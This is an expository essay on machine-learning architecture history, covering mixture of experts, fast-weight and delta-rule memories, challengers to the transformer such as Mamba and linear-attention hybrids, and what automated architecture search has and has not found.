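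Shazeer and colleagues placed a mixture of up to thousands of experts between two LSTM layers and ran only a few of them for each token. The layer handles a token in four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights, which gives a score for each expert. During training, it adds some random noise to the scores.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. A softmax turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1.
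4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The layer runs the first two experts and adds 73% of the first one's output to 27% of the second one's. It doesn't run the other two, so they use no compute. One of the models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* had 4,096 experts with about a million parameters each, but ran only four per token. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was 24% lower than that of ordinary models with about the same compute per token.

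A mixture-of-experts model reached a perplexity of 34.1 after ten passes through the training text, slightly better than the 34.7 of the best earlier LSTM. The training times and chip speeds that Shazeer and colleagues report imply that the mixture-of-experts model needed about a twelfth as many operations as the LSTM and about an eighth as many hours of graphics-card time. The saving in operations slightly exceeds the tenfold threshold, although the two models also differed in ways other than the experts. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain for transformers at no more than twofold.

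Neglect does not explain this delay, since researchers had worked on mixtures of experts ever since 1991. Shazeer and colleagues instead blame several practical obstacles for the failure of earlier attempts to save compute by running only part of a network:

- Graphics chips are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, which means choosing between different calculations.
- Splitting a batch among many experts leaves each expert with too few tokens. If 1,024 tokens each go to four of 256 experts, an expert receives 16 on average, and the chip spends too much time loading that expert's weights.
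- Connections between chips are slow compared with the chips themselves.
- Earlier tests used collections of at most 600,000 images, which were too small to train a very large model.

They solved the batch problem by pooling the tokens from all the machines, so that with 16 machines each expert in this example would get 256 tokens. They also processed all positions in a text together.

The router also tended to send most tokens to the same few experts, which then learned faster and received even more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues added penalties to the loss when experts got unequal shares.

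The version that became valuable was therefore quite different from the one published in 1991. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues had used mixtures of experts as components of a deeper network and suggested running only some of the experts. The delay from that suggestion was four years. Research then spread to other tasks, and *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites systems for multilingual speech recognition, among other works. Mixtures of experts are now common in the largest language models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token.

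### Fast weights and the delta rule

The fast weight programmer of 1991 stored each key and its value by adding their product to a matrix. Similar methods of storing associations date back to at least 1961, as Schlag and colleagues point out, but those methods followed fixed rules and stored patterns that someone supplied. The 1991 network learned which keys and values to store.

This kind of memory became attractive again after the transformer, because ordinary attention needs so much computation on long texts. In 2020, Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the softmax with a simpler function, so the model could keep a running total instead of every key and value. The memory stays the same size, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The next year, Schlag and colleagues showed that this method, called linear attention, is a fast weight programmer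 with an extra normalization step.

Adding each new key-value pair to a fixed-size memory works badly when a value changes. Suppose the memory holds the value 3 under the key (1, 0), and the text then supplies the value 8 for the same key. Addition stores both, so looking up the key returns 11 instead of 8.

The delta rule corrects the old value instead. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published it in 1960 as a way to train a simple network by changing its weights in proportion to its error. Schlag and colleagues applied it to the fast weights:

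W(i) = W(i−1) + β(i)·(v(i) − v̄(i)) ⊗ k(i)

Here v̄(i) = W(i−1)·k(i) is the value the memory currently gives for the key k(i), and v(i) is the new value. The network computes β(i), a number between 0 and 1, from its current input. β(i) is the fraction of the error, v(i) − v̄(i), that the rule corrects. In the example, the error is 8 − 3 = 5. With β = 1, the rule adds 5, and the next lookup gives 8. With β = 0.5, it adds 2.5, and the lookup gives 5.5.

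The rule also reduces interference between similar keys. The earlier example stored 3 under (1, 0), 5 under (0, 1) and 10 under (0.7, 0.7), and simple addition then gave 10 for the first key. If the delta rule stores the same pairs in that order with β = 1, the first key gives about 6.1. This is closer to the correct answer of 3, but overlapping keys still cause some error.

Transformers that use this rule are called DeltaNets. In the original form, each correction depends on the result of the previous one, so training must process the text one step at a time, as with an LSTM. In 2024, Songlin Yang and colleagues regrouped the corrections so that graphics chips can process blocks of text in parallel. *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* shows that several other recent models, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, are also fast weight programmers with different update rules. Some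 language models now use layers of this type alongside ordinary attention.

Fast weights are attractive mainly because they need less compute to process long texts. They are therefore weaker evidence of a large hidden gain than AlexNet, which greatly reduced errors on the task that most of its field cared about.

### What caused the delays?

Most of the delays had more than one cause. The table gives a judgement of how much each one mattered.

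| Cause | Convolutional networks | LSTM | Mixture of experts | Fast weights and delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little compute | Main | Main | Contributed | Contributed |
| Too little data | Main | Contributed | Contributed | Little evidence |
| Missing companion technique | Contributed | Contributed | Main | Main |
| No efficient implementation | Contributed | Little evidence | Main | Main for the delta rule |
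| Neglect | Contributed | Little evidence | Little evidence | Contributed |

Fast weights needed the rest of the transformer. A single matrix memory is of limited use, but a deep stack of layers can do much more with it. Nobody had such a stack in 1991, or the computers to train one on a large amount of text.

Having enough compute doesn't guarantee an efficient implementation. In 2013, a developer with plenty of graphics cards could still have got little from a mixture of experts, because the obvious program would have left the cards idle until data arrived. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) claims more broadly that the available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

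Neglect is the hardest cause to assess, because researchers also neglect designs that give poor results. If computer-vision researchers ignored convolutional networks because the networks did badly on photographs, more interest in 1995 would not have produced AlexNet in 1996. That interest might have produced dropout or better activation functions sooner, as the rebuilt digit reader suggests.

Once the obstacles were gone, researchers took roughly two to four years to exploit several of these ideas. AlexNet came about two years after suitable data and graphics cards were available. Shazeer and colleagues published their paper four years after Eigen and colleagues proposed sparse experts, and DeltaNet came four years after the transformer. These starting points are debatable, but the delays are close to the transformer's, which was about three years.

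### Found early, recognized late

The revivals support the argument from competition in one respect. A small number of researchers, with computers millions of times slower than today's, had already thought of several designs that the field later adopted. In *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2020) dates many of the ideas behind the later boom to less than 12 months of work at his Munich laboratory in 1990–1991. He is not a neutral judge, but the argument holds even if his claim is only partly right. If a few groups could find this much, thousands of researchers have probably covered far more of the possible designs.

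But researchers can propose a good design without learning its value. The calculation for a failed search used d, the chance that the search would have found a large gain if one existed. This combines the chance that somebody proposes the right design with the chance that tests then reveal its value. Suppose, for illustration, that the first is 95% and the second is 40%, which makes d 38%. Someone who began with a 50% chance that a large gain exists should lower it to about 38% after the search fails. If tests revealed the value of every good proposal, d would be 95% and the estimate would fall to about 5%.

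The argument's defenders can answer that the early tests were mostly right. Convolutional networks were of little use for large photographs in 1989, and a mixture of experts saves no compute if it runs every expert. A gain counts as large here only if it appears at the scale where people use the design, and these designs did not yet offer one at the scale of their time. The revivals are therefore stronger evidence that today's unpopular designs will become valuable as chips, data and techniques change than that one of them already offers a tenfold gain.

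That answer is weaker when the missing piece is a technique someone could invent now. The methods that improved the 1989 digit reader needed no new hardware, and researchers could have found them then. A published design that looks mediocre today might need only a better training method, and ordinary tests would not show this.

### Designs that stayed forgotten

These four cases are a biased sample, because people write histories of old ideas that eventually worked. If researchers published 40 distinct designs before 2000 and four came back, a forgotten design had a 10% chance of revival, but if they published 1,000, the chance was 0.4%. Nobody has a good count, so we can't estimate a forgotten design's odds from these revivals.

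The revived designs kept only parts of the originals. AlexNet kept the neocognitron's shared connections but not its method of learning without labels. Researchers have built mixtures of experts from other kinds of statistical model, such as Gaussian processes, but the large language models that use mixtures have small feed-forward networks as their experts. A revived idea can also fail. *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* describes OjaNet, which updates its fast weights with a learning rule from 1982 and did worse than DeltaNet on some sequence tasks.

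A count of failed architectures would also be provisional, because some succeed later. In 2010, the count would have included mixture of experts as a way to build large language models, and in 2015, fast weights.

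## Has any architecture since 2017 beaten the transformer?

No published design has matched the transformer with a tenth of the training compute when compared under equal conditions. Several have reduced the compute needed by small factors, and some of these process long texts several times more efficiently. Developers of leading open models have adopted them, though they usually keep some ordinary attention.

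### Controlled comparisons

The inventors of a new design usually test it in their own code, with settings that suit it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues instead rebuilt about 50 transformer variants in one Google codebase. With a few exceptions, each variant had roughly the same number of parameters or operations as the baseline, which had 223 million parameters. They trained every model on the same 34 billion tokens, nearly always with the same settings, and then tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

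The baseline reached a loss of 1.838, and only 15 variants did better, some of them barely. The best result without extra parameters was 1.789, from an activation function called SwiGLU. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with five times as many parameters, reached 1.758. Two designs that replaced attention with convolutions did much worse, at 1.989 and 2.047.

Most of the successful variants were small changes, had more parameters, or ran more slowly. Most of the others had been developed in the codebase the researchers were using, which suggests that a design's success can depend on details of the surrounding code.

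The unsuccessful variants may have needed different settings. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and the best still had a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. They argue that a really useful improvement should work without special tuning. But that standard favours designs that resemble the transformer, because researchers had already found settings that suit the transformer.

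Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with compute, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. Their results don't include compute-equivalent gains, but interpolating between their transformers gives rough ones:

| Model size | Gain of the Switch Transformer | Gain of the Performer |
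|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.2 | Outside the measured range |
| Small | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| Base | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Large | 1.9 | 0.08 |

A gain below 1 means the new design needs more compute than the transformer. The Performer, an early form of linear attention, needed 2.7 times as much at the small size and almost 13 times as much at the large one. The Switch Transformer's gain grew with size but stayed below 2, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for mixtures of experts. A still larger Switch model did badly, but Tay and colleagues say they scaled it poorly. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, was slightly better than the transformer at the smallest size and fell behind at larger ones.

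Tay and colleagues advise caution about spending a large training budget on a design that drastically changes attention. They suggest this risk explains why most leading language models in 2022 had fairly plain architectures.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over 12 tests. The baseline scored 48.3%, and repeated runs of it typically differed by about 0.2 percentage points. Some of the 19 modifications would probably look good by luck, so the researchers applied a stricter statistical standard. Only two improvements met it, one of 0.9 points and the other of 0.7. One of these two modifications, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

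The results for the larger models are more favourable than the paper's title implies. Seven configurations that had looked at least slightly better than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters finished training at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline at that size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Enlarging the baseline from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, with the same amount of text, raised its score by 1.6 points, so the best configuration helped about as much as making the model 2.5 times larger. However, the larger baseline was trained only once, and if that run scored unusually low, all seven configurations would look better than they are.

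Large developers have since reported success with two of the changes that produced the worst results, hyper-connections and attention residuals. Both alter the path that carries information from one layer to the next. Hyper-connections lowered the average score by 2.0 points, and attention residuals lowered it by 6.1. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses a version of hyper-connections in its V4 models, and Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, reports benefits from attention residuals in a large mixture-of-experts model. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of hyper-connections, which may explain part of the conflict. The case still shows how careful tests of small models could lead researchers to reject a useful idea.

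### What the challengers replace

Most challengers try to replace attention, because it needs more memory and computation as the text gets longer. When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key–value cache. If a model has 32 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 two-byte numbers for a token's key and another 1,024 for its value, each token takes up about 131 kilobytes. A text of a million tokens then takes up about 131 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100, a common chip for running language models.

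State-space models replace the cache with a memory of fixed size, as recurrent networks do. In its simplest form, such a layer computes

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)

y(t) = C·h(t)

where x(t) is the input for the current token, h(t) is the memory, y(t) is the output, and the matrices A, B and C control what the memory keeps, what enters it and what the layer reads from it. In early versions these matrices were the same for every token, so the layer couldn't store a name and ignore a filler word. Albert Gu and Tri Dao removed this limit in Mamba (2023), which computes B, C and the rate of fading from the current token. Mamba's blocks replace both the attention layers and the feed-forward networks. Gu and Dao reported that Mamba generated text at up to five times the rate of a transformer, and that a model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

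In 2024, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues introduced the xLSTM, an updated LSTM. One version replaces the memory cell with a matrix that stores keys and values, much like fast weights. It also removes the gates' dependence on the previous output, so training can process the steps of a sequence in parallel. In 2025, members of the same group reported that xLSTMs with up to 7 billion parameters reached a lower loss than transformers for the same training compute. This contradicts the idea that recurrent designs must scale badly, but the evidence comes mainly from the design's inventors.

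Gated linear attention adds forgetting to the linear attention described earlier. At each step, the layer multiplies its matrix of stored values by a decay factor between 0 and 1, then adds the new key–value pair. Gated DeltaNet combines this decay with the delta rule, which corrects an old value instead of adding to it. Kimi Delta Attention goes a step further and uses a separate decay factor for each dimension of the key. In the notation of *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), the update is

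W(i) = W(i−1)·D(i) + β(i)·(v(i) − W(i−1)·D(i)·k(i)) ⊗ k(i)

where W is the memory, k and v are the new key and value, β is the fraction of the error to correct, and D(i) is a diagonal matrix of decay factors. (The key has already gone through a transformation that the formula leaves out.) Suppose the memory holds 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1). A single decay factor of 0.5 reduces them to 1.5 and 2.5. With separate factors of 1 and 0.5, the layer can keep the 3 intact and reduce only the 5.

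*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared the two methods in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. On the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, lowering the loss by 0.02 at 10^22 FLOP would take about 1.3 times as much compute. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from tiny models trained on different text.

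### The problem of exact recall

In 2024, Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved by counting that a fixed memory can't hold an unlimited amount of text. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, so it can't reproduce every text that contains more than b bits of information. The limit matters when a user asks for an exact detail from a long document, such as one phone number from a directory. A recurrent model has to compress the directory into its fixed memory before it receives the question, whereas a transformer can go back to every entry.

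In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained Mamba models and a transformer, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same text of up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from the input, such as looking up a number in a phone book.

They then built a hybrid in which about 7% of the layers were attention, 43% were Mamba-2 (a later version of Mamba), and the rest were feed-forward. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points, and they predicted that it would generate text up to eight times faster. This is one of the clearest published cases of another architecture beating the transformer under equal conditions, although the hybrid still used attention.

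### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Several developers have since released large hybrids or models with cheaper forms of attention.

| Model | How it combines information across tokens | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba, 2025) | Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer | Over ten times the throughput of Qwen3-32B on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI, 2025) | Three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each attention layer | Up to 75% less cache, and up to six times faster generation at a million tokens |
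| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia, 2025) | Mostly Mamba-2, with six attention layers | 3.3 times the throughput of a similar-sized Qwen model |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Sparse and compressed attention | Most layers read only a small part of a long text, or a compressed version of it |

The 75% figure follows from the layout. If only one layer in four keeps a cache, the 131 gigabytes in the earlier example shrink to about 33.

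Moonshot also fitted scaling curves for the Kimi Linear hybrid and for a model with full attention, and estimated that the hybrid used training compute 1.16 times as efficiently. The hybrid therefore saves only about 14% of the training compute, although it can generate long texts six times faster.

Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. It took a little under 80% of the computing time of an earlier Qwen mixture-of-experts model that uses about as many, which suggests a gain of around 1.3 from the new layers. Alibaba also said that Qwen3-Next outperformed Qwen3-32B for less than a tenth of the training cost, which seems to pass the tenfold threshold. That comparison is a less fair test of the new layers, because Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token and was trained on more than twice as much text. Alibaba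 kept the hybrid layout in Qwen3.5, which has a version with 397 billion parameters, so the design is not limited to small models.

DeepSeek made attention itself more efficient. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 models keep the transformer but change its attention layers, residual connections and optimizer. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the layout of the smaller model, V4-Flash. In 21 of its layers, a small component called an indexer scores the available positions, and attention then reads at most the 512 with the highest scores. Another 20 layers read a cache that compresses every 128 positions into one, so a text of a million tokens becomes about 7,800 entries. These methods keep more detail than a recurrent memory does, but a layer can still miss a fact if the indexer gives it a low score or the compression loses it.

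The altered residual connections in DeepSeek-V4 are a form of hyper-connections. An ordinary residual connection adds each layer's output to a single running total. Hyper-connections keep several running totals and learn how to mix them, and DeepSeek restricts the mixing so that signals don't grow out of control in a deep network. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that Moonshot's attention residuals replace the running total with a weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs. The network computes the weights with attention, so a layer can draw heavily on a much earlier one. Moonshot reports that a model with this change matched an ordinary one trained with 1.25 times as much compute.

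DeepSeek changed the layout again within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Its first two layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the other 38 use a new version of compressed sparse attention. The feed-forward layers are still mixtures of experts.

The Chinese company MiniMax built a 456-billion-parameter hybrid with seven linear-attention layers for each ordinary one, but went back to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025. Its researchers said the hybrid had looked just as good on standard tests but was clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. Moonshot reported the opposite result the same month, but its hybrid used a newer kind of linear attention and a higher proportion of ordinary attention, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

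Outsiders know much less about closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of how their leading models work. MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs* states that transformers power every major language model on the market, but that description is broad enough to cover most of the designs in the table. If one of these companies had privately found a tenfold gain, publications wouldn't show it directly. But its models would probably be much cheaper than rivals', or much better for the same spending, and that would be hard to hide for long.

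### Claims of a break with the transformer

In August 2026, the company Pathway (2026) announced a "post-transformer" model called BDH-CQ. It has 150 million parameters and scored 29.5% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. Each puzzle gives a few before-and-after examples of a visual rule, which the solver must apply to a new case. According to *BDH-CQ* (2026), the examples update the model's recurrent memory, and the model then works towards an answer through repeated internal computation instead of writing out its reasoning.

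Pathway puts the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle. It compares this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2% on its low setting at about 11 times the cost. Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* gives a cost ratio of 57, which matches Luna's price before an 80% price cut. Part of the difference in cost arises because Pathway's model is small and specialized, while Luna is a general language model. Pathway also compares its own computing cost with the price OpenAI charges customers.

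Plain transformers can do almost as well on this test. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, a developer called mvakde reports a score of 27.5% from an ordinary transformer with 28 million parameters. Training it from scratch took two hours and cost $2, or half a cent for each of the 400 puzzles. That is about seven times Pathway's cost per puzzle, but Pathway's figure excludes training. Among other small models, the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45% in 2025 with 7 million parameters, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 20% for a model with only 76,000. A score near 30% is weak evidence for a new architecture, because several very different designs can reach it at low cost.

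Pathway says an independent evaluation reproduced the result. The evaluators treated the system as a black box, so they could confirm its score but not what caused it.

It is also unclear how the design performs at the scale of a leading language model. Pathway's 2025 paper on the underlying BDH architecture reported that it rivalled GPT-2-style transformers at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports a much bolder claim, that early experiments follow transformer-like scaling laws from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters. The upper figure is close to the size of DeepSeek-V3, so the claim needs detailed published results. Even if it is right, it would not show that the design scales better than a transformer.

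Other companies have raised or are seeking money to look for a successor. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years and founded Core Automation, which is working on new learning algorithms and architectures that scale better than transformers. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that he thought such fundamental research was no longer possible at OpenAI. He wants models that need 100 times less data, and was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Another company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million. It estimates that people learn with 100,000 to a million times less data than current models, and it is considering replacements for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.

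Both companies want to save data, so even if they succeed, their designs might not save compute. Neither plans to change only the architecture.

Some newcomers have narrower aims. Manifest AI is developing "power retention", which gives a model a rolling summary of its input and drops less relevant information, according to *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs*. Accelerated Understanding uses neural operators, which predict how physical quantities change over space and time, instead of a transformer. The company told Reuters that its model had handled 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt (*AI founders who walked away from Bezos' Prometheus to model the universe*). But the model is for physics, so its success would be little evidence of a better design for language.

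Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said he would bet on another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. These bets show that some well-informed people doubt the search is over, but not that success is likely, since an investor who expects a hundredfold return can profit from an idea with a 5% chance of working.

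### Cheaper to run, slightly cheaper to train

Researchers have kept finding improvements since 2017, which suggests they haven't run out. Hybrid layers and attention residuals each seem to save between a tenth and a quarter of training compute, according to companies that have an interest in the result. Gains of that size add up over the years, even if some overlap.

Compute-equivalent gain measures only savings in training, so it leaves out most of the value of these designs. Suppose a new design has a training gain of 1.16 and needs a sixth of the compute to generate text. If a developer currently uses equal amounts of compute to train and run a model, the new design reduces the total by a factor of 1.9. If running the model takes nine times as much compute as training it, the total falls by a factor of 4.2. The sixfold saving applies only to very long texts, so most users would save less.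 But developers now train reasoning models partly on the models' own long answers, so more efficient generation also reduces the compute needed for this part of training.

The lack of a tenfold training gain since 2017 is only modest evidence that such gains are rare. If research effort doubled every four years, total searching has grown only about fivefold since June 2017. By the earlier calculation, which assumes independent draws, that much more searching without a tenfold gain should only slightly lower the probability that the tail is heavy.

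## What has automated architecture search found?

Neural architecture search uses a program to propose designs, train them and keep the best, so that more designs can be tested than people could build and test by hand. Since 2015, such programs have tested tens of thousands of designs and improved several existing ones. None produced the transformer, and most couldn't have, because it was not among the designs they could propose.

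### How a search works

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide a search into three parts:

- The search space is the set of designs the program may propose. A whole network involves too many choices, so researchers usually let the program design one small block, called a cell, and then repeat it.
- The search method decides which design to try next. It can pick at random, alter copies of the best designs so far (evolution), or train a second network to propose designs that score well (reinforcement learning).
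- The evaluation method estimates how good a design is. Full training is the most reliable but also the most expensive. Cheaper methods stop training early, or let all the candidates share one set of weights so that each new one doesn't start from nothing.

The best-known example is a pair of searches by Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. The first looked for a convolutional network to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels square, into ten categories. It repeated four steps:

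1. A small LSTM, called the controller, writes a description of a network one choice at a time. In the basic version, it picks each layer's kernel height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of kernels from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also picks which earlier layers feed into the new one.
2. A graphics card trains that network on 45,000 photographs.
3. The program tests the network on 5,000 others and cubes its accuracy to get a reward. Cubing exaggerates differences, so accuracies of 95% and 90% become rewards of 0.86 and 0.73.
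4. If the reward is above the recent average, the program adjusts the controller to make the same choices more likely. If it is below, they become less likely.

With 64 options per layer, a 15-layer network has about 10^27 versions, not counting the connections between layers. The program trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics cards. The search lasted two weeks according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, and 28 days according to another survey, *AutoML* (2019). It therefore took between about 270,000 and 540,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics card).

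The best network misclassified 4.47% of the test photographs. Zoph and Le then added 40 kernels to each layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65%. Two versions of DenseNet, a hand-designed network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%. The better one used a parameter-saving layer that the search space did not include. So the search roughly matched the best human designs of the time.

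The second search was for a recurrent cell to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank. The space held about 6×10^16 cells, and Zoph and Le let the controller try 15,000, or one in four trillion. The best model it found reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. When they put the cell into a Google translation system built for LSTMs, the BLEU score rose by 0.5 with the same amount of computation.

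The new cell led language modelling only briefly. In 2017, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* set a new Penn Treebank record with an ordinary LSTM and better training methods. The same year, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* used automated search to tune the training settings of several existing designs, including the new cell. It found that standard LSTMs with suitable protection against overfitting beat more recent models. Much of the apparent gain from new cells came from comparing them with badly tuned LSTMs.

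### Searches around the LSTM

Two earlier studies had looked for a better LSTM. *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) used an evolutionary search. The search program kept the 100 best designs and randomly changed copies of them, for example by swapping an activation function or replacing an addition with a multiplication. Each new design first had to memorize five symbols, and about 1,000 of the 10,000 designs passed. The program then tested those on arithmetic, artificial computer code and the Penn Treebank, using an average of 220 training settings per design. In total, it tried 230,000 combinations of design and settings.

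One design beat the LSTM on all three tasks. It also narrowly beat the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler 2014 relative of the LSTM. When the researchers added dropout to the language models, a variant of the LSTM did best.

The most useful result was about a training setting. Developers usually start an LSTM with small random weights, which puts the forget gate at about 0.5. The memory and the training signal that passes back through it then halve at every step, so only 0.1% is left after ten steps. Adding 1 to the gate's input raises its starting value to 0.73, which leaves about 4% after ten steps. With this change, the LSTM nearly matched the GRU. The search through 10,000 designs gained little beyond this setting, which Felix Gers and colleagues had described 15 years earlier, in 2000. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many people who used LSTMs didn't know about it.

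Greff and colleagues instead tested the LSTM part by part. They made eight variants, most of which removed or simplified one component, such as a gate. They trained the standard LSTM and each variant with 200 random combinations of settings on each of three tasks: recognizing speech, recognizing handwriting and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. The 5,400 runs took about 15 years of processor time.

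No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM on any task. Removing the forget gate or the output activation function made the results clearly worse on all three tasks. The learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in results between settings. A researcher who compared two variants with one learning rate could therefore easily have mistaken a lucky setting for a better design.

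### Is the search better than chance?

A good architecture search method should beat a program that picks designs at random. Zoph and Le reported that their controller did, but they trained every candidate for a fixed number of passes through the training data, which is a compute-intensive way to run a random search.

Li and Talwalkar strengthened random search by stopping unpromising designs early, which left more compute for the others. They compared it with ENAS, a leading method that shares weights between candidates and, according to *AutoML*, takes about ten hours on one graphics card. Random search got an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against 2.89% for ENAS, and a perplexity of 56.4 on the Penn Treebank, against 56.3. DARTS, a newer method, still did better. Combining random search with shared weights set a record on the Penn Treebank for designs found by automated search. Li and Talwalkar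 also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared several search methods with the average design drawn at random from the same space. Many of the methods barely beat that average, and the training recipe affected the final score more than the choice of design did.

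When random designs perform nearly as well as searched ones, most of the performance comes from how people defined the search space. They chose the operations, the layout of the cell and how cells are stacked. Nearly every design within those limits performs well, so the search is choosing among designs of similar quality.

### Searches that improved the transformer

After 2017, researchers applied the same methods to the transformer. The Evolved Transformer (2019) came from an evolutionary search that began with the transformer and could combine self-attention with convolution. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) describes the winning design as having two parallel paths, one using self-attention and the other convolution, and reports that it translated better than a model with self-attention alone. But in the later comparison by Tay and colleagues, the Evolved Transformer's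 small advantage disappeared at larger sizes.

*Primer* (2021) searched at a finer level by changing the basic operations in a transformer's program. Two changes gave most of the improvement. The first squares the output of the rectified linear unit, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −2 still gives 0. The second adds a small convolution after attention computes its queries, keys and values. This convolution mixes each number with the corresponding numbers at nearby earlier positions.

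In its inventors' tests, Primer needed about a quarter of the training compute of a standard transformer at 500 million parameters. At 1.9 billion parameters, it matched a transformer on a set of language tasks with about a third of the compute. Most hand-made changes since 2017 have shown smaller gains. Nvidia has used one of Primer's changes, the squared rectified linear unit, in its Nemotron models. Primer's gain over today's transformers is probably smaller, because many of them use SwiGLU, which behaves like the squared unit for many inputs.

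*AutoML-Zero* (2020) searched a much wider space. It used evolution to build learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, starting from empty programs and without ready-made layers or training rules. This produced small neural networks trained by gradient descent. When the search started from an existing algorithm instead, it adapted the algorithm to the task, adding something like dropout when overfitting was a problem and a falling learning rate when training had to be fast.

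These results show that a program can find important ideas without being given them as components. But people already knew all of these ideas, and the tasks were tiny, such as telling two categories of small images apart. A program searching a wider space must test more candidates, so each test has to use less compute.

### Why no search produced the transformer

By June 2017, researchers had run several large searches for better networks, including networks for text. The table lists what they kept fixed.

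| Search | Amount of searching | What every candidate had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Jozefowicz and colleagues | 10,000 designs | A recurrent network |
| Greff and colleagues | 5,400 runs | An LSTM with at most one change |
| Zoph and Le, images | 12,800 designs | A stack of convolutional layers |
| Zoph and Le, text | 15,000 designs | A recurrent cell that combines the current word with the results of the previous step |
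| Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* | Several hundred runs | A recurrent translation network |

The transformer was outside all of these search spaces. In Zoph and Le's text search, for example, none of the 6×10^16 cells could access an earlier word directly, so information from the fifth word could reach the fiftieth only by passing through every step between them. Zoph and Le already knew about attention, the transformer's crucial operation. Their controller used a form of it to choose which layers to connect, but couldn't put it into the networks it designed.

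Small test tasks were another obstacle. The Penn Treebank has only about a million words, and Jozefowicz and colleagues trained on stretches of 35 steps. The transformer's advantage appears to grow with compute, and its direct links between distant words matter less when the text is short. Even if a search had produced something like a transformer, that design might well have scored below a tuned LSTM and been discarded.

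The tests were so small because larger ones would have taken too much compute. The base transformer took 96 GPU-hours to train. Training 12,800 designs for that long would have taken 1.2 million GPU-hours, or about two months on Zoph and Le's 800 GPUs. At a more modern test size of 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, 12,800 runs would take about 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train one of the largest language models of 2023.

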